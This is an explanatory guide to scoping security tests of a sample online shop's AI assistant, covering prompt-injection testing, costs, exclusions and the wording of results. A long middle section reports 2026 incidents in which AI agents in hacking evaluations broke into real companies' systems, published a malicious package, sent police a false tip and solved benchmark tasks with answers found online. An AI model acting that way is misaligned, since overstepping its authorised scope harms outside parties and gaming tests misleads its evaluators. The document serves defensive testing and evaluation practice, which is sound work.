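Devansh recommends automated attacks on every model update and a thorough expert assessment every three to six months. The automated attacks are good at catching regressions, such as an old attack that works again after someone edits the system prompt. At the price Cartagena and Teixeira paid for their runs with simulated tools, 2,520 attempts would cost about $18 in model fees, although an engineer still has to maintain the suite and read its results. Forty hours of expert work at, say, $200 an hour would cost $8,000, but an expert can notice that the shop's new gift-message field lets strangers write to the model, which no existing test would cover.

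Automated suites become outdated even if they run regularly. Developers fix the attacks in them, and providers may train new models to resist the published ones, so the pass rate can rise while new attacks remain just as effective. The agent's tools also change. If the shop renames its email tool from "send_email" to "send_message", a test that looks for the old name will report that no email was sent. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score for completing ordinary tasks fell by 13.7 percent when they altered the tools as a developer might. An agent that has trouble using a changed tool may also fail at the attacker's task, and the suite will record that failure as resistance. An invented web address in an old test can also become a real company's domain.

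The shop can check the suite the same way it would check an automated attacker, by regularly running it against a copy of the assistant with a known security flaw, such as an email tool that accepts any address. After each visit from the experts, the shop should add their successful attacks to the suite, along with several new wordings of each attack.

The shop could schedule the experts' visits just after its two model changes, when it has to repeat every test of the real model anyway. It should bring them in sooner if it adds a new kind of input or lets the assistant do something new, such as change a customer's password.

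## Leaving the limits of the test unclear or unenforced

The experts who attack the sample assistant also need to know where to stop. The limits of a test are set by permission from someone entitled to give it, a list of the systems that testers may and may not touch, and technical controls that block access to anything off limits. The shop's manager can permit attacks on the chat page, the staff console and a copy of the ticket archive. Only the courier can permit attacks on its own server, and nobody at the shop can permit testers to break into a customer's inbox.

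Unlike a person attacking a website, someone testing an AI agent doesn't choose every target, because the agent chooses some itself. Suppose a tester plants a review that tells a shop's assistant to email order histories to a made-up address. If the email tool sends real messages and the address's domain belongs to a real company, that company now has the shop's data, even though the tester touched only the review form.

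The best-documented failures of this kind happened in 2026, in tests of how well AI models can hack. AI developers and government institutes run these tests with the model as the attacker, and often switch off its safeguards to see the most it can do. The shop, by contrast, wants to know how other people could attack its assistant. But in both cases software chooses actions that can affect outsiders, and the shop's testers may also use an AI agent, as CodeWall did against Lilli.

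Agents have also crossed boundaries in tests unrelated to hacking. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5, working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, but Anthropic didn't discover the incident for more than two months. In another test, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

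### A fictional company with a real domain

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, in six runs, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve secret text called the flag. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

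In the most serious incident, Irregular had invented a target company without realising that its name matched a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. It took passwords and keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from a live system. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased research model that couldn't reach its own target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

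In September, Anthropic (2026) raised the count to four incidents, involving seven runs in all. While collecting records for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, it had found transcripts that its first search missed. These included the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

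OpenAI's models attacked a real website in an Irregular exercise too. Again, the prompt said there was no internet access, but the connection was open and the fictional target's name matched a real domain (OpenAI, 2026). Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference that his company had not set up the isolation as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations.

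Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) relays criticism, first made in The Record, that Irregular did not say how many real-world attacks there were in total and worded its report so that several break-ins sounded like one, and Anthropic's description gives this criticism some support.

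The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Anthropic says its prompt put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and in September it added that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says the instructions for the scenario with the shared name included the internal addresses where the model would find its target. Both could be true, since giving a model an address doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. Anthropic published the record of the package incident but initially withheld the others to protect the organisations affected, so outsiders couldn't compare the wording.

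### Internet access without rules

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a real attacker's. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

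According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents were to attack and several systems that were out of scope. But AISI hadn't set rules for their use of the internet. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's explanation that the need for such rules wasn't clear beforehand, partly because the developers had trained these models to follow standards of behaviour. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the publication that the agents clearly went beyond the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions".

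Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled safeguards. AISI partly agreed in its account, saying it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards riskier methods, although some agents crossed the boundary even with all the instructions they needed. Two of Anthropic's incidents also began when a model couldn't reach its target. Testers should therefore check by hand that Bob's dummy order exists and that an attacker could reach it by the intended route before they send an agent to find it. They should also give the agent a way to end the run and report that it can't finish.

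### Three errors and how to prevent them

A scope that simply tells testers to "stay within the test environment" would leave all three of these errors in place:

| Error | What happened in 2026 | Equivalent at the shop | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong belief about the environment | Anthropic and Irregular thought that the exercise had no internet access | The manager thinks the test copy can't send real email | Send a message from the test copy to an outside mailbox that the shop owns, and see if it arrives |
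| An ambiguous target | An invented company shared its name with a real domain | A dummy customer has an email address that belongs to someone | List exact addresses, and use a domain ending in ".test", which nobody can register |
| Permission without stated limits | AISI gave agents internet access to download tools but no rules on its other uses | Testers may "use email as an attacker would", so one writes to a real employee | List the permitted recipients and messages, and block the rest |

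The errors can combine, as when Opus 4.7 reached the real company because the connection was open and the names matched. A different name might have protected that company, but the exercise would still have been unsafe, because the research model looked for other targets when it couldn't find its own. If the connection had been closed, neither model could have reached an outside company that way.

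A few trial runs may not reveal an open connection. Irregular says the incidents usually happened late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Trying the connection directly is quicker and more reliable. Testers should repeat that check before every round and look up every invented name again, as Irregular now plans to do continuously.

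### How much a written limit helps

In July, Anthropic thought that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. It withdrew that description in September. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they acted recklessly to complete the task. This view is more credible than one that moved the blame elsewhere, because it reflects worse on Anthropic's own products. Irregular still sees nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, mainly because the real site was so poorly protected. The poor protection may explain why the models could break in easily, but it doesn't explain why they kept going.

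Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the information they were given. Opus 4.7 had recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. For that model, a clear statement of what was permitted might have prevented much of the damage.

By contrast, stronger hints that Mythos 5 was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model stopped its attack in the original run after realising that the target was real, but carried on in most of the restarted runs.

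In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to apply elsewhere because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even so, relying on an instruction alone to enforce the scope would be a considerable risk.

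The wording of the instruction also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the first wording still forbids using it, while the second forbids nothing and gives the model a reason to treat every real website as simulated. The same applies to human testers. A tester who reads that the staff console "contains only dummy accounts" may try anything on an account that looks real, while one who reads "use only these ten accounts" has a rule to follow even if the shop has copied real accounts by mistake.

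Technical controls have to block whatever instructions fail to prevent. For the sample assistant, the test copy could send its email to a server that accepts every message and delivers none. Testers could then see what the assistant tried to send, and to whom, without a stranger receiving it. An imitation payment service could do the same for refunds. Isolation can fail even when it is set up properly. In a separate incident in July 2026, which SC Media also discusses, OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

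Someone therefore has to watch the test and be able to stop it. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation. None of the organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed the break-ins on their own.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it checks. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Another set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. At the shop, an alarm should go off when the assistant addresses an email to anyone outside the list of dummy customers, whatever explanation it gives. The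 person who receives the alarm needs authority to stop the test without first finding the manager.

### Why six runs in 141,006 is not a failure rate

An agent left its test in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The runs came from many exercises, but all six cases came from three scenarios with particular faults, so the overall rate doesn't show that agents almost never leave their tests. Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of runs in those three scenarios. If there were 600, the rate in them would be 1 percent, and if there were 60, it would be 10 percent.

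The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed one. That search looked for unauthorised access to real systems, so it wouldn't have counted a run in which Claude reached a real website but found no way in. Four of the six runs attacked the same company because of the same naming error, so they are more like one repeated mistake than four separate failures. The total also combines different models, all running without their usual safeguards.

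Adding irrelevant transcripts lowers the rate without making anything safer. Seven runs in 481 million would be about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations has the same weakness, because it mixes runs that had a tempting real target with runs that didn't.

AISI's rate was far higher, with agents taking unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs (8 percent). Mythos 5 alone did so in 9 of 43 (21 percent). Those aren't general rates either, because the exercise was hard and sometimes misconfigured, the agents had internet access by design, and the runs weren't independent, since later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The shop can't use either organisation's figures to predict how often its assistant will email a stranger, but it can count how often that happens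 in its own test copy, where the messages aren't delivered.

One run can also harm many outsiders. A single run put the malicious package on 15 systems, but in a count of runs it is equal to a break-in at one company.

### Answers from outside the exercise

Loosely enforced limits can spoil a test even if nobody outside it is harmed. CAISI searched its evaluation records for cases in which a model had succeeded in a way the evaluators hadn't intended. Some of these cases came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises from past competitions for human hackers. Competitors had published their solutions, and the models had internet access. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved an exercise with an answer or walkthrough from the internet three times, and the older o3 had done so once. All four were scored as successful hacks, although they measured the ability to search the web.

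The same thing happened in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real software bugs that programmers have since fixed. CAISI gave the models internet access so they could install the software they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used it to read a newer version of the code that contained the fix. AISI's agents also had internet access for downloading tools and used it for another purpose.

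These cases were rare, though CAISI warns that its search may have missed some, and they would have changed the overall scores only slightly. But the models CAISI caught using online answers were among the more capable ones, so the error inflates the stronger model's score and could grow as models improve. Blocking internet access isn't always enough, since CAISI also found that agents had discovered one Cybench answer in a settings file inside the test environment.

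Crossing the boundary can also make a score too low. A model that spends hours attacking a stranger's website may run out of time for the exercise, and its failure would then be weak evidence that it couldn't have succeeded.

The shop's testers could make a similar mistake. Suppose they use an AI agent to attack the assistant and learn a secret code in Bob's dummy order. If the agent can open the folder where the testers keep their list of codes, it can report the right one without talking to the assistant. The result would look like a serious leak, and the shop might spend a week trying to fix a flaw that doesn't exist. Testers should keep the codes where the agent can't access them and require the record of the conversation as proof. They should also read the records of successful attacks, which is how CAISI confirmed its cases.

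### Realism against risk

Irregular and AISI argue that some tests need internet access. Real attackers look up known flaws, download tools and use outside services, so a model tested without any of these may seem less dangerous than it is. A developer could then release it with too few safeguards. Schneier defends such tests more broadly, arguing that refusing to measure what models can do won't stop criminals from using them.

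Anthropic now wants tests to run without internet access by default. Its practices for outside testers allow exceptions if the testers and Anthropic can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its stated scope. In October 2026, the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

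The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Irregular and AISI are asking for controlled access. An agent that needs three software packages can have them without access to the rest of the internet. METR's evaluation software, Hawk, lets an evaluator lock down a test environment or list the hosts it may reach. Such limits preserve less realism in tests of how a model finds its own tools, and those tests may need wider access under close supervision.

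The choice is easier for the sample assistant. The test copy has to reach the hosting company's model and the imitation mail and payment services, and it can also connect to the courier's test server if there is one. The shop loses almost nothing by blocking everything else, because an attacker's ability to browse the web has little to do with whether the assistant issues a wrongful refund. If the testers use an AI agent as the attacker, they can give it a saved collection of published attacks to read.

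### Changes since the incidents

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. It reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it has tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations, and can now resume most of its work. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to check the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state the permitted targets and actions, and monitor the run live. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees scope, isolation and stop conditions with outside testers.

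The Australian government guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, dated November 2026, similarly recommends limited permissions, passwords and keys that expire quickly, and a practised emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It covers test environments, not products in use, so the shop could follow it for the test copy but would need separate controls for the live assistant.

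Irregular has promised an open white paper on good practice, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI plans to contribute. A shared standard would help smaller customers, who can't inspect a testing company's network themselves. The paper would be more useful if it also explained Irregular's own error in detail. Bloomberg notes that Lahav has disclosed few technical details, even in an 11,000-word post in August.

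A commentary in SC Media proposes contract terms for defects discovered after a test has ended. Contracts usually require testers to report problems they notice during the client's own test. The proposed terms would also require them to tell a client about a serious defect discovered during someone else's test if the client's runs had used the same environment. The client could then ask which of its past runs were affected. To be able to answer, the testers would keep a dated record of each run, with the version of the test environment, the network rules in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and where the evidence is saved.

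These are one commentator's proposals, and they would add some cost to a small contract. Anthropic's experience is a good argument for them, because its first search missed an incident even though the company had its own records and a strong reason to look. Suppose the shop's testing company discovers in April that its block on outgoing email wasn't working from 12 to 16 January. If it kept a record of each run, it can tell the shop the same day that 60 of the 240 attempts fell in that period, and the two can check those 60 for messages to real people. If the testing company kept only the final report, the shop would have to treat all 240 as suspect, and the mail logs needed to check them may be gone.

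## Choosing what to test when not everything can be tested

Records of every run, repeated attempts, adaptive attackers and new tests after each change all cost money. Suppose all of this took the shop 60 tester-days for the sample assistant. At eight hours a day and $200 an hour, it would cost $96,000. If the assistant saves the shop $50,000 a year in staff time, the manager can reasonably object that a complete test costs more than the system is worth.

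The manager is right to refuse the complete test. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, lets companies consider the cost of a security control and their own tolerance for risk, and the same reasoning applies to tests. But the $50,000 is a poor limit by itself, because the assistant could cost the shop more than it saves, for example by emailing thousands of shoppers' details to a stranger. Removing a risk may also take less work than testing it. If the email tool could send messages only to the address on the shopper's account, a few hours of checking that code would replace days of trying to persuade the model to email other addresses.

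### Deliberate and accidental exclusions

Any scope that the shop can afford will leave things out. A deliberate exclusion, unlike an accidental one, has a reason, a written record and a named owner with the authority to accept the possible loss. Suppose the shop's developers add gift messages to the order records and don't tell the person writing the scope. Nobody tests whether a gift message can carry instructions to the model, and nobody has agreed to take that risk. A manager who reads the final report can't tell whether gift messages passed or were never tested.

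*AI security testing*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP's AI Exchange, tells testers to report the kinds of threat they didn't test, because "coverage gaps are findings". It also lets testers skip attacks whose risk the client would accept anyway, but says to keep them on file in case the client's circumstances or risk tolerance change.

The shop can find accidental exclusions by logging everything the model receives for one day and tracing each piece of text to whoever could have written it. Gift messages would show up in that log even if no diagram of the system included them. ETSI requires companies to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, which also helps find these exclusions. The scope should then list every input and tool identified this way as either tested or excluded.

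The reason for an exclusion should concern the risk. "Another team pays for that" explains how a gap arose, but it isn't a reason to accept the gap. Zeltser describes settling doubtful cases by asking whether the client is responsible for patching the flaw, and admits that the answer isn't satisfying. That question would mislead the shop, because the hosting company maintains the model but the shop pays for a wrongful refund. It is better to ask who bears the loss, and that person should usually be responsible for the exclusion.

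A long list of exclusions can also become a way to avoid blame. If a tester attaches 50 of them to a contract and the manager signs without reading, the shop has a record of the exclusions, but nobody has decided to accept them. The list should be short enough to read, start with the largest possible loss, and go to each owner separately. If an owner refuses to accept an exclusion, the shop has to find the days to test what was excluded or change the assistant.

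### Twenty tester-days for the sample assistant

Suppose the manager approves 20 tester-days, or $32,000. The shop can rank the twelve input-tool pairs by multiplying the chance of at least one successful attack in a year by the damage it would do. The figures below are invented. In a real shop, the finance, support and development teams would have to guess them together.

| Pair | Chance in a year | Damage | Chance × damage |
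|---|---|---|---|
| A review triggers an email | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| A chat message triggers a refund | 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| An incoming email triggers an email | 15% | $50,000 | $7,500 |
| A chat message triggers a look-up | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| A review triggers a refund | 10% | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| A past ticket triggers an email | 5% | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| An incoming email triggers a look-up | 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
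| A past ticket triggers a refund | 10% | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| An incoming email triggers a refund | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| A chat message triggers an email | 10% | $5,000 | $500 |
| A past ticket triggers a look-up | 4% | $5,000 | $200 |
| A review triggers a look-up | 5% | $2,000 | $100 |

The guesses are rough, so the shop should check how much the order depends on them. The review that triggers an email would stay first even if its chance were only 10 percent. The pairs in second and third place are too close to rank reliably. The ticket that triggers a look-up would rank no better than ninth even if its chance were five times higher.

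The ranking covers only attacks through the model. An attacker who guesses a staff password doesn't need any of them, so the shop has to set aside time for the ordinary software as well. The 20 days might go as follows:

| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Set up the test copy, dummy customers and imitation mail and payment services, and check that nothing reaches a real person | 2 |
| Send requests from the hostile stand-in to all three tools | 1 |
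| Test the login, chat page and staff console, and follow requests between them | 3 |
| Check whose tickets the software fetches for whom | 1 |
| Attack: a review triggers an email | 4 |
| Attack: an incoming email triggers an email | 2 |
| Attack: a chat message triggers a refund or a look-up | 2 |
| Attack: a review triggers a refund | 1 |
| Attack: a past ticket triggers an email | 1 |
| Write the report | 1 |
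| Retest fixes | 2 |

The testing days don't follow the ranking exactly. The two chat pairs together account for $14,000 but get only two days, because the stand-in can quickly show whether the software lets Eve act on Bob's order. The ticket that triggers an email gets a day mainly because one successful attack could cost $60,000. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom see them.

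Testers should start with the stand-in, since its results may free up time. If the software blocks every email to an outside address, they can cut the time on reviews from four days to one and spend the other three on items further down the list. The scope should therefore name someone who can approve such a change during the test. Zeltser advises asking the client before work starts whom to contact if the work seems to be going beyond its scope.

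The testers will attack six of the twelve pairs with the real model. Those six account for $48,500 of the $53,800 in the last column, or about 90 percent. That doesn't mean the test removes 90 percent of the risk, because testers can miss flaws and the shop still has to fix the ones they find. The other six pairs, worth $5,300, become exclusions, along with anything else the testers can't reach:

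| Left out | Reason | Owner | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming emails that trigger a look-up or refund | $3,000 a year; the stand-in test checks that the software blocks other people's orders | Head of customer support | The assistant starts to answer emails from suppliers |
| Past tickets that trigger a refund or look-up | $1,700 a year; the limit on each refund is $200 | Finance manager | The refund limit rises |
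| Chat messages that trigger an email, and reviews that trigger a look-up | $600 a year | Manager of the online shop | The email tool can send attachments |
| The hosting company's training data | The shop has no access to it | Purchasing manager | The hosting company reports poisoned data, or the shop changes supplier |

The stand-in test covers part of the first two rows, but not refunds that the software permits, such as one for Eve's own worn shoes. The written exclusion should make that clear, and might read: "We did not test whether text in a past ticket can make the assistant refund worn shoes on the customer's own order. The finance manager accepted this risk on 12 January and will review it by 12 July, or sooner if the refund limit rises."

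### The price of repetition

The hosting company charges for every run, in addition to the cost of tester-days. Suppose the testers have 40 test cases and want 300 attempts at each, enough to put the success rate below about 1 percent if none succeed. That makes 12,000 runs. At an assumed $0.05 a run, the bill is $600, which is small compared with $32,000 for the testers. At an assumed $2 a run, it is $24,000, the price of 15 tester-days.

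A run can cost that much more because an agent's software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens in a one-step run and 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 420,000, in a 20-step run. The longer run has 20 times as many steps but 210 times as much text to process, and the price of processing it rises by the same factor unless the hosting company discounts text it has already processed. A tester should therefore try a few typical runs and note their price before promising 300 of each.

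People's time can cost more than the model. If a language model judges the 12,000 results and wrongly flags 3 percent of them, someone has to read 360 false alarms, which at two minutes each takes 12 hours and costs $2,400, four times the cheaper model bill. Using a program to check the refund ledger and outgoing mail instead avoids most of this reading. If each run lasts five minutes, 12,000 runs take 1,000 hours one after another, or 20 hours with 50 running at once. The shop would then need 50 separate sets of dummy orders, so that one run can't use up another's refund.

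The shop can save most of the money by running some cases more often than others. It could run all 40 cases 20 times each (800 runs), then run the five cases in which a success would do the most damage another 280 times each (1,400 runs). At $2 each, the 2,200 runs would cost $4,400 instead of $24,000. The testers should choose the five cases before the first round so that they can combine the results of both rounds.

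This saving also creates an exclusion. An attack that works 14 percent of the time could plausibly fail 20 times in a row, so the shop knows much less about the other 35 cases than about the five. Their owner should accept that limit in writing, as the finance manager did for old tickets.

### What frameworks and laws ask for

A published framework can help the shop notice what it has left out. The most detailed comparison is between OWASP AI Exchange, which describes how to test, and ETSI, which sets out what companies should do over a system's whole life:

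| Subject | OWASP AI Exchange | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Plant text through the routes an attacker could use, and check who can retrieve what | Record where public training data came from, and check data and inputs |
| Tools | Send tool requests straight to the access controls, without the model | Give the system only the permissions it needs |
| Repetition | Run tests several times and report rates; no number given | Not mentioned |
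| Retesting | After fixes, and regularly, at least before deployment | Recommended after major updates |
| Limits on testers | None in the test procedures | Not mentioned |
| Does it bind anyone? | No | Not by itself |

ETSI's entries on data and tools are rules for building and running a system, so a tester has to turn them into tests. ETSI requires companies that run an AI system to test it before deployment ("shall"), but only recommends that they use independent testers with relevant skills ("should"). Under this wording, a company could send each attack once and claim to have met the testing requirement.

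EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the same document, lists no directive or regulation attached to it. A customer could still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. The shop could do the same with its testing company but would have to add the number of attempts and the limits on testers itself.

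OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is more useful as a list of ideas. Its first full version came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. It contains 32 named tests for applications, models, infrastructure and data, including tests for poisoned training sets and for plugins that exceed their limits. Some, such as those for biased content and for users who rely too much on AI, fall outside a security assessment. A shop with 20 days would have to choose among the tests, and its own ranking is a better basis for that than the guide's order.

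The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) focuses on agents. It covers topics such as agents that gain extra permissions, memory tampering and risks from suppliers, and describes red teaming as continuous work on whole workflows as well as on the model. The Alliance is a nonprofit, and its guide, like the OWASP guides, has no legal force of its own.

The shop can still use the template by Scarfone and colleagues to set limits on testers, and the classification by Vassilev and colleagues to describe the attacker. Both documents come from NIST, the US standards agency, and a private shop is not required to follow either.

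The EU AI Act is legally binding, but many of its duties depend on the type of system and the company's role. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. According to ETSI, a company that creates or adapts an AI system can be a "provider" under the Act, a company that runs one can be a "deployer", and a deployer that changes the system can also become a provider. The shop wrote its assistant's system prompt and tools, so it should ask a lawyer which role it has and whether the assistant counts as high-risk before assuming that the hosting company's compliance is enough.

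### What breaches cost

A manager who has to justify $32,000 may look for the average cost of a breach. The figures most likely to turn up come from IBM's yearly survey, which the Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducts and IBM sponsors and analyses. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. It contains two sets of figures about AI that readers can easily confuse:

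| | Attacks on AI systems | Attacks made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A hidden instruction makes an assistant leak data | A criminal imitates a manager's voice to get a password |
| How common | About one in five of the organisations | One in four malicious breaches |
| Average cost | $5.89 million for prompt injection, $6.07 million for model inversion | About $6 million |

Model inversion means working out private training data from a model's answers. The figures for attacks on AI come from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), and those for attacks made with AI from IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. Only the middle column of the table is relevant to testing the sample assistant, because a criminal who imitates the manager's voice would be just as dangerous to a shop with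 no AI.

Even the figures for attacks on AI need careful reading. The survey covered only organisations that had already had a breach, so one in five is not the chance that an ordinary company will have its AI attacked. One fifth of 602 is about 120 organisations, and only some of those had a prompt injection, so a few very large losses could have greatly raised the average. The share seems to be rising, as American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* gives it as 13 percent of 600 organisations in an earlier edition of the survey.

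IBM also found that 92 percent of the organisations with an attack on their AI lacked proper access controls for it. Only 40 percent of all the organisations reported using such controls, so about 60 percent would have lacked them anyway, and the 92 percent figure is weaker evidence for testing permissions first than it looks. The gap between 60 and 92 percent still suggests that access controls help, although organisations that have them may be more careful in other ways too. The most common causes of these breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27 percent) and badly configured cloud services (27 percent), which is a reason to keep the three days for ordinary software in the shop's budget.

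IBM sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. Coverage elsewhere doesn't measure the costs independently. For example, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) puts the cost of inversion and prompt injection attacks at roughly $6 million, but takes the figure from the same survey.

None of these figures measures the cost of a scoping error. To estimate that, researchers would need to know what each organisation's last assessment had covered, then compare losses at organisations that had tested the attacked component with losses at similar ones that hadn't. IBM's averages combine both groups with organisations that had never tested anything.

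The shop would also be misled if it used an average from this survey in its own budget. Lowering the chance of a $5.89 million loss by one percentage point would be worth $58,900, well above the test's $32,000 cost. But the largest loss in the shop's own ranking is $100,000, and lowering the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth $1,000. By the shop's figures, the whole test pays for itself only if it prevents about 60 percent of the $53,800 in expected yearly losses. A manager who doubts it will prevent that much might choose ten tester-days and a more restricted email tool.

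### Wording the result

When the manager asks again after the 20 days whether the assistant is safe, the testers can't know that it is secure, though they may be tempted to say so. It would be better to report that they had no success in 300 attempts on these three pairs, on this version. That statement is still ambiguous, because 300 could be the total or the number for each pair. If the testers divided 300 attempts equally, with 100 for each pair, an attack on any one pair could plausibly still work 3 percent of the time. With 300 attempts per pair, the limit is about 1 percent.

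| Tempting wording | Wording that the test supports |
|---|---|
| The assistant is secure. | In 300 attempts with 30 wordings of a product review, the assistant of 12 January never emailed a shopper's details to an outside address. |
| The assistant resists prompt injection. | Two testers who knew how the filter worked spent four days revising reviews and found none that worked. They did not test past tickets that promise refunds. |
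| The refund flaw is fixed. | The attack worked in 10 of 100 attempts before the change. The software now blocks refunds on other customers' orders, and all 12 variations of the request failed. |
| Customers' data is safe. | In 900 questions, the software never fetched another customer's ticket. We did not test the hosting company's servers. |

OWASP AI Exchange asks for the steps to reproduce each finding and how often it recurred. It also asks testers to consider whether the client could accept the harm, given the attack's likelihood and whether an alert would let staff stop it in time. Testers can help with that judgement, but the person who bears the loss should make it. The report should therefore state "the attack worked in 2 of 300 attempts" separately from "the finance manager accepts this risk", and record the manager's name and the date with the second statement.

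Testers sometimes notice a problem they had no permission to test, such as a staff password in a help document. Zeltser cites a tester who reports everything found, even outside the scope. The shop's testers should likewise report the password without trying it, and list it separately so that nobody assumes they searched all the help documents.

The first sentence of the summary should state the version, the attack and the number of attempts, because a salesperson may copy that sentence into a brochure without the rest. If the shop wants something shorter for its customers, it can write that outside testers attacked the assistant for ten days in January and, if true, that the shop fixed the flaws they reported.
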